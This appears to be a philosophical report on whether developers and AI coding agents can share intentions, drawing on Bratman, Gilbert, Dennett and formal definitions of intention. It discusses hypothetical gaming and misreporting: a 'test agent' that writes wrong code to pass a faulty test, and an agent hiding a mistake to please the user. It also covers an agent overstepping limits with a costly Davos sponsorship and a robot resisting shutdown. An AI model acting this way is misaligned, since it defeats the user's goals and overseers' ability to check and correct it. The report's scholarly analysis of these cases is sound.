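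Butterfill argues that each of these strategies, which philosophers usually treat as rivals, is right for some cases, because people can think and act as a theory describes. Two people facing a pile of dirty dishes might regard themselves as the subjects of one intention to wash them. They might instead attribute preferences to the pair and each do their part, or read Bratman and deliberately form the intentions he lists. Their choice would influence what they think and do, so it would be reasonable to accept that the corresponding theory could be true of them. Butterfill admits that this seems to imply that any theory is acceptable, and asks theorists to say what they are trying to explain without presupposing their own theory.

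His advice helps with Marta and José. Their intentions explain why they are unlikely to reach the bank, while their joint commitment, if they have one, explains why Marta could complain if José stopped. A developer has reason to care about both, since she wants to predict what her agent will do and be able to hold it to what it accepted. But living out a theory requires a point of view. Butterfill notes that a baker can have a theory about how dough rises, while the dough has no perspective on itself.

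### When an agent accepts an instruction

If the developer asks for a correct date program and the agent replies "Sure, I'll make sure it's correct", the reply is similar in form to Harry's answer to Gina. Since Gilbert allows less explicit expressions of readiness, starting work without replying might count too. But if training has made the agent say "Sure" to every request, the word is poor evidence of readiness. It would be better evidence from an agent that sometimes refused or asked to change the terms.

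Pressure to accept would not prevent a joint commitment. Gilbert thinks that someone who agrees to play tennis because the other player threatens to blow up his house can share the intention to play, and owes the other player the game. Nor would inequality prevent one, because people can agree in advance that one of them will decide for both. In Gilbert's example, Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he says "Okay!" An agent might accept the developer's authority in the same way, and her instructions would then commit them both. They would also need an understanding that she can call off the job on her own, because otherwise the concurrence criterion would require her to get the agent's agreement first.

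It is harder to say whether the agent could owe her anything. In *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019) sketched how a robot museum guide might handle commitments. The robot asks a visitor to follow and checks that he does. If he falls behind, it stops, looks back and asks whether everything is all right. If it goes too fast and he calls "Wait for me!", it recognises the complaint, apologises and slows down. They had not yet implemented this design, but a similar robot, Rackham, had guided visitors at the Space City museum from 2002 to 2005. Rackham's software used commitments mostly to set up the task and hardly at all during the tour.

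A robot could apologise as Queenie does without having the obligation that Queenie has. Fernandez Castro and colleagues distinguish descriptive expectations, which are predictions, from normative ones. A friend who always has a beer may surprise people by not having one, but a friend who refuses to give up his subway seat to an older person invites blame. A visitor might have either kind of expectation about the robot, and its apology would not show which was appropriate. On Gilbert's account, others would have standing to rebuke the robot only if it had helped to impose the commitment by its own will. This obligation is not a moral one, so an agent with a will to commit might owe its developer something without being a moral agent.

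Joint commitment also poses a difficulty on the human side. In *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, Salice and Michael (2017) point out that joint commitment involves the notion of a group, so people would have to be able to identify with a robot as a fellow group member.

Commitments are useful partly because they reduce uncertainty. Fernandez Castro and colleagues list uncertainty about whether a partner is motivated, whether the two agree on how to proceed, and whether each knows where the other stands. The agent's "Sure" may settle the plan, but if the correctness agent and the test agent would both say it, the developer is still unsure of the agent's motivation.

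Suppose the test agent can commit itself and was ready to be bound when it accepted the request for a correct program, although it cared only about passing the tests. On Gilbert's account, it shares the developer's intention, and it breaches that intention when it makes the program give the wrong answer about 1 March 1900 to satisfy her faulty test. Gilbert's account also makes it a breach to carry on after she points out the mistake, because people with a joint commitment may not capriciously reject each other's reasonable proposals. On Bratman's account, they shared no intention that the agent could breach, because it never intended its plans to mesh with hers, though it may have failed in an obligation. If its "Sure" expressed no readiness to be bound, they do not share an intention on either account.

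A joint commitment governs what the parties do and say, so the hidden aim does not itself breach it. As long as the tests are sound, the test agent keeps the commitment just as well as the correctness agent does. If the developer had asked only for the tests to pass, the test agent would keep the commitment even if it gave the wrong answer about 1900. So on Gilbert's account, a developer could establish that she and an agent share an intention, and that the agent has done its part so far, without learning what it will do when a test is wrong.

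## Whether an AI agent has intentions that could be shared

Gilbert's account requires an agent with a will to commit, and Bratman's requires one with intentions and plans. So far this report has assumed that the developer's two coding agents have these. Some writers deny that any existing AI system does, while others think some systems may have intentions or states much like intentions. Another view is that people and machines can cooperate in a way that is more than tool use but less than sharing an intention.

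### Derived and intrinsic intentionality

In philosophy, a state has "intentionality" if it is about something, as beliefs, fears, perceptions and intentions are. So if none of an AI agent's states are about anything, the agent cannot intend that a program be correct.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality, where intentionality means being about something. When someone looks at a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard," her thought has intrinsic intentionality. It means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C has only derived intentionality, because it is about the temperature only for the people who design and use thermometers. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, but it has not made a mistake.

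When a coding agent writes "I'll make sure the program is correct", the sentence is about the program, if only because the developer can read it that way. The dispute is over whether anything in the agent is about the program regardless of how she reads it. If nothing is, then when she compares her intention with the agent's, she is only comparing it with her own interpretation of the agent.

### Miller's piano movers

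Seumas Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, uses the example of two men lifting a piano onto a truck. On his "collective end" theory, they act jointly if each intentionally does his part, believing that the other is doing his, and both work towards the same end. They must also have true mutual beliefs that these conditions hold. Their ends must depend on each other, as they do here because neither man can get the piano onto the truck alone. Two soldiers who happen to fire at the same armed drone don't meet this last condition. One hit would give both what they want, but either could destroy the drone alone, so neither has his aim because the other has it.

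Miller then replaces the men with robots. Two robots could each lift one side, adjust to each other's movements and get the piano onto the truck. He calls each robot's contribution a "functional doing", because it serves a function that people gave the robot, and he calls the lifting a "joint doing" instead of a joint action. A man and a robot can also lift the piano together. The man has an end and the robot has a function, and having the piano on the truck fulfils both.

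Miller denies that robots have beliefs or intentions. He holds that anyone who has such a state could, at least in principle, be conscious of it. He also argues that robots cannot choose their ultimate ends, though they may select the means to ends that people chose. He thinks this keeps robots out of roles that involve working out what a shared aim requires as circumstances change. For example, the Allies' aim of winning the Second World War did not settle whether to use atomic bombs, and political and military leaders had to decide what winning would consist of.

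However, people often work towards ends that someone else has set. An employee can intend to finish a report that she would never have chosen to write. Miller could answer that she chose to take the job. That choice makes her a rational agent in his strong sense, but it is not obvious that she must be one to intend to finish the report.

Miller's idea of a function also fits programmed machines better than trained ones. The developer of the date program wanted both of her agents to produce a correct program. If an agent's function is whatever its developer wanted it to do, the correctness agent and the test agent have the same function, so the idea doesn't distinguish them. Miller allows that functions might have a causal analysis instead. The two agents could then have different functions, because different things would cause each of them to change the program. The developer could compare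 each agent's function with her own end, even if that function was not an intention.

### Sampling, choosing and the look of cooperation

Keshet concludes that language models are not morally responsible for what they produce. On his view, moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Someone who deliberately deceives another person expresses a commitment to doing so and can be blamed, while someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure cannot. Bearing a commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own, and Keshet argues that language models have neither.

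Keshet supports this by describing how language models work. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same request can get different answers. He points out that this randomness does not make anyone the author of the result, though it may look like choosing between alternatives.

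Keshet is right about randomness, but a developer can remove it by having the procedure always pick the most probable token. The harder question is how the model arrived at the probabilities. When a coding agent gives the correct leap-year rule a high probability, it may have weighed that rule against others or reproduced a pattern from its training text. Keshet thinks it always reproduces a pattern. Training rewards the model for capturing statistical regularities in language, and he does not think this gives it any grasp of what the words refer to. In his view, even a model that writes out several explanations and selects the most consistent one does not treat them as competing reasons.

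Keshet adds that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, and be unable to reconcile the two. This matters for shared intention because an agent that accepted a request and then ignored it, without registering any conflict, would not have committed itself to anything. But some coding agents run tests and revise their plans when the tests fail. If Keshet counts this too as mere simulation, his argument depends on the claim that nothing a language model does means anything to the model, rather than on inconsistency, and no amount of consistent behaviour would refute that claim.

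Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, also denies that people and current AI systems share intentions, as part of a proposal about who should pay when AI agents cause harm. Yao compares working with an agent to Bratman's (1992) conditions for shared cooperative activity. Agents adjust to a user's feedback, break the user's goal into steps and keep track of a long exchange. This behavior resembles mutual responsiveness, interlocking subplans and persistence, and it leads users to trust the agent more and check it less. Yao calls the result a "functional illusion" of such activity, because current systems form no we-intentions, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in common knowledge.

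One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman said he could not pay and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

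The case shows why the illusion is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the agent had no intentions, since a human assistant could exceed his instructions in the same way. Yao assumes, without arguing at length, that current systems cannot share intentions. The legal proposal doesn't need that argument, because it uses Bratman's conditions to find where an interaction went wrong rather than to establish what the agent is.

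People also can't tell whether they share an intention with a machine from how it feels to work with one. In *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) had people perform a task with the humanoid robot iCub. They used behavioural measures and recordings of brain activity to look for a sense of joint agency, the sense of control people have when they bring something about with others. On the behavioural measures, participants had this sense when the experimenters presented iCub as an intentional agent, but not when they presented it as a mechanical artefact. The presentation changed how participants saw iCub, but it did not give the robot intentions. A developer's feeling that she and her agent are acting together therefore reflects how she sees the agent and doesn't show that it shares her intention.

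### Evidence that language models represent and act

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into two questions, whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether those models have stable dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first and leave the second open.

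They check whether language models meet conditions for representation drawn from several philosophical theories. The conditions are that internal states carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arise through a selection process such as evolution or training.

Their main example is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activity carried information about a board that the model had never been shown. In another test, the researchers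 removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model played those games just as well, which it could not have done by memorising them.

Goldstein and Levinstein use such results to argue against the claim that a system trained to predict words can only parrot them. Representing the world may be a good way to predict words. For example, an internal model of physics would help a system predict the next line of a physics textbook. They also note that some systems now take in images as well as text.

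This does not fully answer Keshet's objection. Goldstein and Levinstein concentrate on theories that explain representation in terms of physical processes, and set aside theories on which representation depends on conscious experience or cannot be explained further. If a state is about a board whenever it carries the right information and plays the right causal role, Othello is good evidence of aboutness that does not depend on a human reader. The experiment does not address the question if the state must also mean something *to* the system. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what representation is, and more experiments of this type would not resolve it.

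A model could represent a game board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein look first to games for evidence about action. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as the proposer after playing as the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more striking. These agents divide a large task into smaller ones, write and debug code across many files, run tests, and try again when a plan fails. Many write a plan in bullet points and then follow it. It seems natural to say such an agent believes something about the code, wants to satisfy the user, and intends to carry out its plan.

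They then give reasons to doubt that an AI agent has intentions that could be shared. The agent's goals come from the user's prompt. Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. What an agent does may also reflect a mix of influences from its training and instructions, with no clear priority among them.

These doubts do not all count against sharing an intention. The agent may get its goal from the developer's request, but people often come to share intentions in the same way, as when Harry agreed to Gina's suggestion about the library. Yao also describes personal agents, such as those running on OpenClaw, that keep memories from one session to the next, so not all agents lack memory. The patchwork is more worrying, because if different influences take over at different points in a job, there may be no single aim to compare with the developer's.

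Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each session might involve a different agent, so an agent asked to play chess would want to win and have no interest in the poem the user requested yesterday. Alternatively, the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

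If each session is a separate agent, the developer could share an intention with the agent writing her date program, but that intention would end with the session, and what today's agent accepted would not bind tomorrow's. If every session serves the goal of pleasing her, the agent lasts beyond a single session, but correctness is only a means to its goal, much as it was for the test agent. Such an agent might not mention her mistake about 1900 if it predicted that she would not enjoy hearing about it.

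### Williams's five marks of intention

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams asks whether any internal state of a language model has five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He relies heavily on Bratman for the last two. He explains the properties in the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

Intentions have a directive function, meaning that they should lead to changes in the world. An intention to put beer in the fridge should lead to beer being there, whereas a belief that there is beer in the fridge should change if there is none. Intentions can also concern the distant future, such as retiring in one's sixties. They can be abstract too, since someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having settled which job or how to get it.

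The fourth property is commitment. A person can want both to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight, but a person who intends to eat the cake has decided to eat it. Intentions should therefore be consistent with each other, and people do not usually reconsider them without a reason. The fifth property is a role in planning. An intention to go on holiday next summer leads to further intentions, such as an intention to buy tickets, and rules out plans that conflict with it.

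Williams applies these tests to two kinds of internal state, function vectors and output features. Function vectors explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples. If a prompt contains "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", the model continues with "down" without being told to give opposites. To construct a function vector, researchers find the components of the model that contribute most to its success and combine their average outputs into a single vector, which represents the task and causes the model to perform it. Output features directly affect how probable the model makes a particular word. Researchers have studied them in a model writing rhyming couplets, where a feature for the last word of a line can be active well before the model reaches that word.

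Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise how the two candidates do:

| Property | Williams's findings, as Friedman and Duede report them |
|---|---|
| Directive function | Plausibly present in both, in some models |
| Distant outcomes | Present over short distances, at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | Present in both |
| Commitment | Doubtful, because rejected alternatives still influence the output |
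| Planning | Partial, because the states constrain each other but do not fully exclude conflicts |

The doubt about commitment comes from how models write couplets. A model may be set to end a line with "hat" while a feature for "cat" still influences the words leading up to it. A person who had decided on "hat" should have stopped considering "cat", so Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are not intentions in the same sense as ours.

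Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available. A traveller who intends to drive might pack lightly in case the car breaks down and she has to take the train. She is still committed to driving, even though the fallback affects how she packs. The model's "cat" could be a similar fallback. To find out, researchers could check whether the model switches to "cat" only when something makes "hat" unsuitable, or also when the wording changes slightly. Switching after a slight rewording would suggest that the model isn't committed to "hat" in the way the traveller is committed to driving, since she would still drive if someone phrased a question about her journey differently.

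Ten tokens is also very little compared with a coding job. The developer's plan to correct faulty tests has to last from her first request until the program is finished, and so would any intention the agent shared with her. An agent might manage this without a long-lasting internal state by writing its plan down and rereading it, as people do with shopping lists. But a list guides a shopper only because she still intends to shop, so the written plan doesn't explain why the agent follows it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) proposes looking for internal states that form before an action begins, can guide the same action in different environments, and persist while the model carries it out. Such states would be better candidates for intentions than a feature for a rhyme.

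In the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams calls his overall result mixed. He finds states that resemble intentions in many, "perhaps surprising" respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. In the podcast, he doubts that "Do language models have intentions?" has a yes-or-no answer. Intention may be a cluster of properties that a state can have to a greater or lesser extent, and he thinks reporting which of them a model has could be more informative than answering yes or no.

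### Between tool use and sharing

If intentions come in degrees, cooperation might too. Philosophers have already considered this for small children and animals. In *Shared Agency Without Shared Intention*, Asarnow (2020) points out that leading accounts such as Bratman's rely on intentions that are part of plans, which not every agent can form. Small children and some animals still interact in sophisticated ways, and Asarnow argues that agents who do not plan can act together. Anna Strasser has defended the possibility of asymmetric joint action between people and artificial agents, in which the artificial partner does not have to meet every condition that the human does. Baking with a toddler is similarly asymmetric, because the father holds the plan and adjusts it to what the child does.

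The comparison supports the idea that acting together does not require two adult planners, but it is less clear that AI agents meet whatever lower standard remains. A toddler clearly wants things, although she may be unable to plan an afternoon. A coding agent can produce a detailed plan, but people doubt that it wants anything. An account designed for agents with desires but no plans may therefore not extend to a coding agent, which may have no desires.

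Yao's classification avoids this difficulty by describing how a person's plan relates to what the agent does, regardless of the agent's internal states. A person who controls each step, as with a calculator, is using a tool. In collaborative planning, the person usually sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, although the agent can also recommend an action for the person to carry out. In "autonomous drift", the agent changes its subgoals or takes new kinds of action without checking with the person. These categories apply to stages of an interaction, so one job can pass through several.

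The date program starts as collaborative planning, because the developer asks for it and the test agent decides how to write it. The difficulty comes when the agent makes the program give the wrong answer about 1 March 1900. It could claim that the developer authorised this answer by writing the tests. In the Davos case, Yao asks whether the sponsorship was part of a shared plan about means or something the agent chose without proposing it to Heyneman. By the same standard, the test agent departed from the developer's plan if it saw that the right answer conflicted with the test and did not ask her which she wanted. If it never noticed the conflict, it is harder to say that it departed from her plan.

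Yao proposes that courts settle such questions using the interaction log. A log can show where an agent departed from the plan, but this is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. As long as the developer's tests are sound, the correctness agent and the test agent could produce the same log, and by Yao's standard both would count as collaborating with her.

Anyone who holds a graded view also needs to specify which features of shared intention are present, and to what degree. An agent whose directive state lasted only ten tokens could barely serve the functions Bratman assigns to shared intentions, even if the state's content matched the developer's aim exactly. An agent that kept its aim for the whole job but would not revise its plans to fit the developer's could coordinate with her for a long time, then fail when their plans conflicted. Both agents share something with her to a degree,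 but she would need to take different precautions with each.

### What "matching intentions" would mean

For Miller and Keshet, the phrase "matching intentions" does not apply when one of the parties is an AI agent, because only the developer has an intention. The developer can still ask whether one outcome would satisfy her end and fulfil the agent's function, as it did in the case of the man, the robot and the piano. She can also ask what the agent will do with a faulty test, but she has to put the question in terms of functions and causes rather than intentions.

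If the answer to Goldstein and Levinstein's open question is yes, a human's and an AI agent's intentions can literally match. The developer and the correctness agent would both intend that the program be correct, in the same sense that two people can intend it. That alone would not make the intention shared, because the agent might care about correctness without caring at all about working with her.

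Williams's approach makes matching a matter of degree, but an agent's state can vary both in how much it resembles an intention and in how closely its content fits the developer's intention. The test agent might have a stable, committed state that guides its plans but is directed at the wrong thing. Another agent might have a weak, easily disrupted state directed at exactly what the developer wants. The two agents could get the same score if a single number measured how well their intentions match hers. She could reasonably trust the second agent with a short job and check it often, but checking the first against her own tests would not reveal the problem.

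## Whether an agent's dispositions settle what it intends

If sound tests cannot reveal an agent's aim, the developer could ask what the agent would do if the tests were unsound. That is a question about the agent's dispositions, meaning what it would do in given circumstances, even if they never arise. Some philosophers think a complete list of an agent's dispositions would settle what it intends. Others think intention is an inner state, and that two agents could share every disposition but intend different things.

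Both sides can start from two pilots in Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which Di Nucci quotes in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the school is next door and that his bombs will kill the children. He has worried about this and decided that destroying the plant is worth it. The pilots could drop the same bombs and kill the same number of children. But Terror Bomber uses the deaths to weaken the enemy, while Strategic Bomber only expects them as a side effect.

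Moral philosophers use the pair to discuss the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible even when intending the same harm would be wrong. Di Nucci argues that the pair does not support the doctrine. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman was mainly interested in the everyday psychology behind it.

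### Three questions for each pilot

Bratman distinguishes the pilots by three roles that an intention plays. First, someone who intends something has to work out how to do it, so Terror Bomber has to decide what time of day to attack and which bombs to use on the children. Second, an intention rules out conflicting plans. Suppose a troop movement would help the war effort but lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Ordering it would conflict with Terror Bomber's intention but not with Strategic Bomber's plan. Third, an intention guides conduct. If Terror Bomber learns in midair that the children have moved to another school, he will try to bomb them there, while Strategic Bomber will fly on to the plant.

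Each role corresponds to a question about what a pilot would do if circumstances changed. If he learned that the school closes at noon, would he bring the raid forward? Would he cancel a useful troop movement because it would save the children? Would he follow them to a new school? Terror Bomber would do all three and Strategic Bomber would do none, even if nobody watching the actual raid could tell the two pilots apart.

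Di Nucci points out that the story leaves many details open, such as whether Terror Bomber has a munitions plant to attack at all, but he finds that the three roles distinguish the pilots however these details are filled in. Even if the munitions are stored under the school, only Strategic Bomber has to think about which bombs will penetrate the ground.

Other questions about what the pilots would do are less useful. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school for its own sake if that had been his only option. But that is what he would have come to intend, not what he intends now. Similarly, a coding agent may now intend to write a correct program even though it would cheat if it found the job impossible. It is more useful to ask what the agent would do if the circumstances in which it carries out its plan changed without giving it a reason to adopt a new plan.

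The pilots' beliefs and desires may not distinguish them either. Di Nucci considers a version in which both want to weaken the enemy and believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each do so. He asks where the difference in intention could come from. An answer can be found in Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention*, which notes that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. The plan they settle on guides their later actions in a way that their ordinary beliefs and desires do not. So if any of the pilots' dispositions show what they intend, it is the ones each has after settling on his plan.

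### The case that dispositions are all there is

On a dispositional view, to intend the children's deaths is to be disposed to pursue them in the ways the pilots' answers describe, so the answers are not evidence of some further state hidden in the pilots' heads.

Daniel Dennett developed one version of this view from 1971 onwards, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program. In practice, she does better to assume that it wants to win and will make the best move it can find. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. The predictor treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. In Dennett's view, if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour over a wide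 range of situations, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

Dennett denies that this makes beliefs and desires a convenient fiction. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone, including the exact finger movements and sounds the stockbroker uses to order shares. But they would miss that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order, and he thinks this pattern is as real as the physics.

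Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) each wrote a paper called *Radical Interpretation*, about how we could work out someone's attitudes from scratch. Davidson's interpreter doesn't know what a speaker's sentences mean or what he believes, and she can't work out either without the other. But she can observe which sentences he accepts as true and in what circumstances. To get started, she has to assume that he is mostly right and mostly consistent, which Davidson called the principle of charity. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes.

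Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. One constraint is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour reasonable. Lewis supports the dispositional view only in part, because the physical facts about Karl include what goes on in his brain.

The best argument that dispositions settle intention is that an intention with no effect on anyone's dispositions would be very strange. Suppose a man says he intends to stop smoking, but there are no circumstances in which he would smoke any less or even feel that he had slipped. We would say that he does not intend to stop. And if two people could share every disposition and still differ in intention, even a lifelong friendship could not show someone whether their friend had ever meant to keep a promise.

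The view also avoids prejudice about what minds are made of. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* quotes Michael Dummett's claim that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would deserve as much credit for knowing the language as a human, however its mechanism worked. Block opposes this view but thinks it contains some truth. If we had traded with Martians for years and enjoyed their films, we could not decide that they were unintelligent just because their psychologists reported inner workings different from ours.

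### Testing an intention by guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a mathematical definition of intention that can be applied to behaviour. They begin with an informal test, under which an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would not have wanted to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so by this test she intended them to grow.

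One example is a robotic surgeon that removes brain tumours. A patient has a low chance of surviving surgery and no chance without it. The robot operates and the patient dies. To test whether the robot intended the death, we suppose that withholding surgery would also lead to death. Withholding surgery would still be worse for the robot, which operated for the small chance of survival, so it did not intend the death. If the patient had lived, the robot would have intended the survival, because it would have had no reason to operate on someone who was sure to survive without surgery.

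The test also distinguishes the two pilots. If the children were certain to die whether or not the pilot flew, Terror Bomber would have no reason to fly, but Strategic Bomber would still have his reason.

To make the test exact, Ward and colleagues use structural causal influence models. A model of this kind is a diagram of causes and effects that includes the agent's decision, the other variables that matter (some of them left to chance), and the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. A policy is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes. On their subjective definition, the model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Write π for the agent's policy, π′ for another that it could have followed, and *Y* for a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if, for some π′,

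expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when *Y* is fixed as π would have made it,

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The agent's reason for choosing π over π′ is then to bring about *Y*.

The second condition excludes side effects. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough alone. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Keeping her money would be just as good only if all three benefits were guaranteed anyway, so she intends all three. Guaranteeing her a place on the mailing list as well would make no difference, so she doesn't intend that. The full definition applies the same restriction to circumstances. If a viewer falls asleep with a video app running, the algorithm that chose the video did not intend him to "watch" it in that case, because he would have "watched" whatever it showed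 him.

Under this definition, both of the developer's coding agents intend a correct program, but only the test agent intends the tests to pass. Suppose the test agent gains 1 if the tests pass and loses 0.2 for the effort of fixing the leap-year rule. Fixing the rule is then worth 0.8 to it, and leaving the rule alone is worth 0. If someone rigged the test file so that every program passed, leaving the rule alone would be worth 1, so the test agent intends the tests to pass. It also intends the program to be correct, because if a correct program were guaranteed, sound tests would pass without that effort. The correctness agent gains 1 only if the program is correct. Leaving the rule alone would still be worth 0 to it if the test file were rigged, so it doesn't intend the tests to pass.

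Ward and colleagues accept this kind of result. They want an agent that intends an end to count as intending the steps needed to reach it, so a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, and also to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. This helps with what *The Doctrine of Double Effect* calls the "closeness problem", the difficulty of separating the intended part of an action from the merely foreseen part. Jonathan Bennett suggested that Terror Bomber needs the children only to seem dead, so he may not intend their deaths. By the formal definition he does intend them, because in his plan their deaths cause the belief that they are dead.

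### A theorem about behaviour and intention

The subjective definition depends on what an agent believes. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he does not know who it is. The beliefs of a real AI system are hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that mentions neither beliefs nor utility. It treats the agent as a list that pairs every possible change in its environment with the policy it would then adopt. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it would change its policy once the outcome was guaranteed, again counting only the smallest sets of outcomes.

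They prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that after every possible change it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility. The second is that the agent follows π instead of π′ only if π is strictly better, so it follows π′ if the two are equally good.

For the proof, first suppose that the agent switches from π to π′ when an outcome is guaranteed, but did not subjectively intend the outcome. By the subjective definition, π had a higher value than π′ has with the outcome guaranteed. Guaranteeing what π would have caused anyway does not change the value of π, so π is still the better policy and an optimal agent would not have switched. In the other direction, suppose that the agent subjectively intends the outcome. Then guaranteeing it makes some π′ at least as good as π. If π′ is better, an optimal agent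 switches to it, and if the two are tied, it switches by the assumption about ties. Without that assumption, a surgeon might operate out of indifference even when the patient's survival was guaranteed, and its behaviour would not show that it had intended the patient to survive.

Someone who thinks that intention is an inner state can also accept this theorem, so it doesn't prove the dispositional view. Under the theorem, an ideally rational agent's dispositions are a perfect guide to its intentions, as a perfect thermometer is a guide to heat. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a utility function to maximise, which is close to assuming that it has aims. Without these assumptions, the behavioural definition applies even to very simple systems. A thermostat turns the heating off if the sun has already warmed the room, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Dennett was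 willing to say something like this about thermostats. Ward and colleagues say that it is more appropriate to ascribe intentions by their definition the better a system can be modelled as rational, and they admit that it is unclear how far language models can be modelled this way.

The theorem also concerns what the agent would do after every possible change to its environment, but anyone testing a real agent can try only some of those changes.

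### Scoring a driver

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works from a limited number of scenarios. It is meant for use after an accident, for example when a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian and investigators want to know whether the car's software acted as if it intended to hit her.

The method compares the software with the best and worst possible drivers for the purpose of causing the collision. Let *P* be the probability of a collision with the actual driver, and let *P*max and *P*min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable driver could have produced from the same position. The "scope of agency" is *P*max − *P*min, which measures how much the driver's choices mattered. The "intention-quotient" is

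(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

If the probability of a collision could have been anywhere between 10% and 60%, and the actual driver made it 50%, the scope of agency is 0.5 and the intention-quotient is 0.8. Both measures are averages over the moments before the collision, with the quotient weighted toward moments when the driver could affect the probability more.

In the simulated case, a parked truck hid the pedestrian and the road was slippery. The first driver's intention-quotient was high, at 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so it could have done little to change what happened. Cano Córdoba and colleagues required a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They therefore generated similar scenarios, in which they varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. They counted an average quotient of 0.75 or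 more as evidence that the driver intended the collision, and 0.25 or less as evidence that it did not. Three drivers gave these results:

| Driver | Scenarios needed | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intention |

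Nobody could have confidently told the drivers apart in the original scenario, but a single scenario that gave the driver more control showed a clear difference between them.

The method needs an accurate model of the environment, and investigators using it cannot observe what the driver believed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention. They link their approach to Davidson's principle of charity, because investigators must supply a model of what the agent knows before they can interpret what it does.

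A more serious problem is that the intention-quotient measures how effectively an agent brings something about, and agents can be very effective at causing side effects. With the school next to the plant, Strategic Bomber makes the children's deaths almost as likely as anyone could, so his intention-quotient for killing them is close to 1. It would fall only if the investigators thought to include scenarios in which the children had moved. Ward and colleagues' test handles this better because it is applied to the deaths directly. But someone still has to think of applying it to them, and a developer who has never considered that an agent might care about her test file has no reason to try rigging it.

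### A machine that looks up every reply

The opposing view is that even a complete list of dispositions does not settle what goes on in a mind. Block defends this view about intelligence by arguing against the claim that a system is intelligent if it can give sensible replies to anything anyone might say to it.

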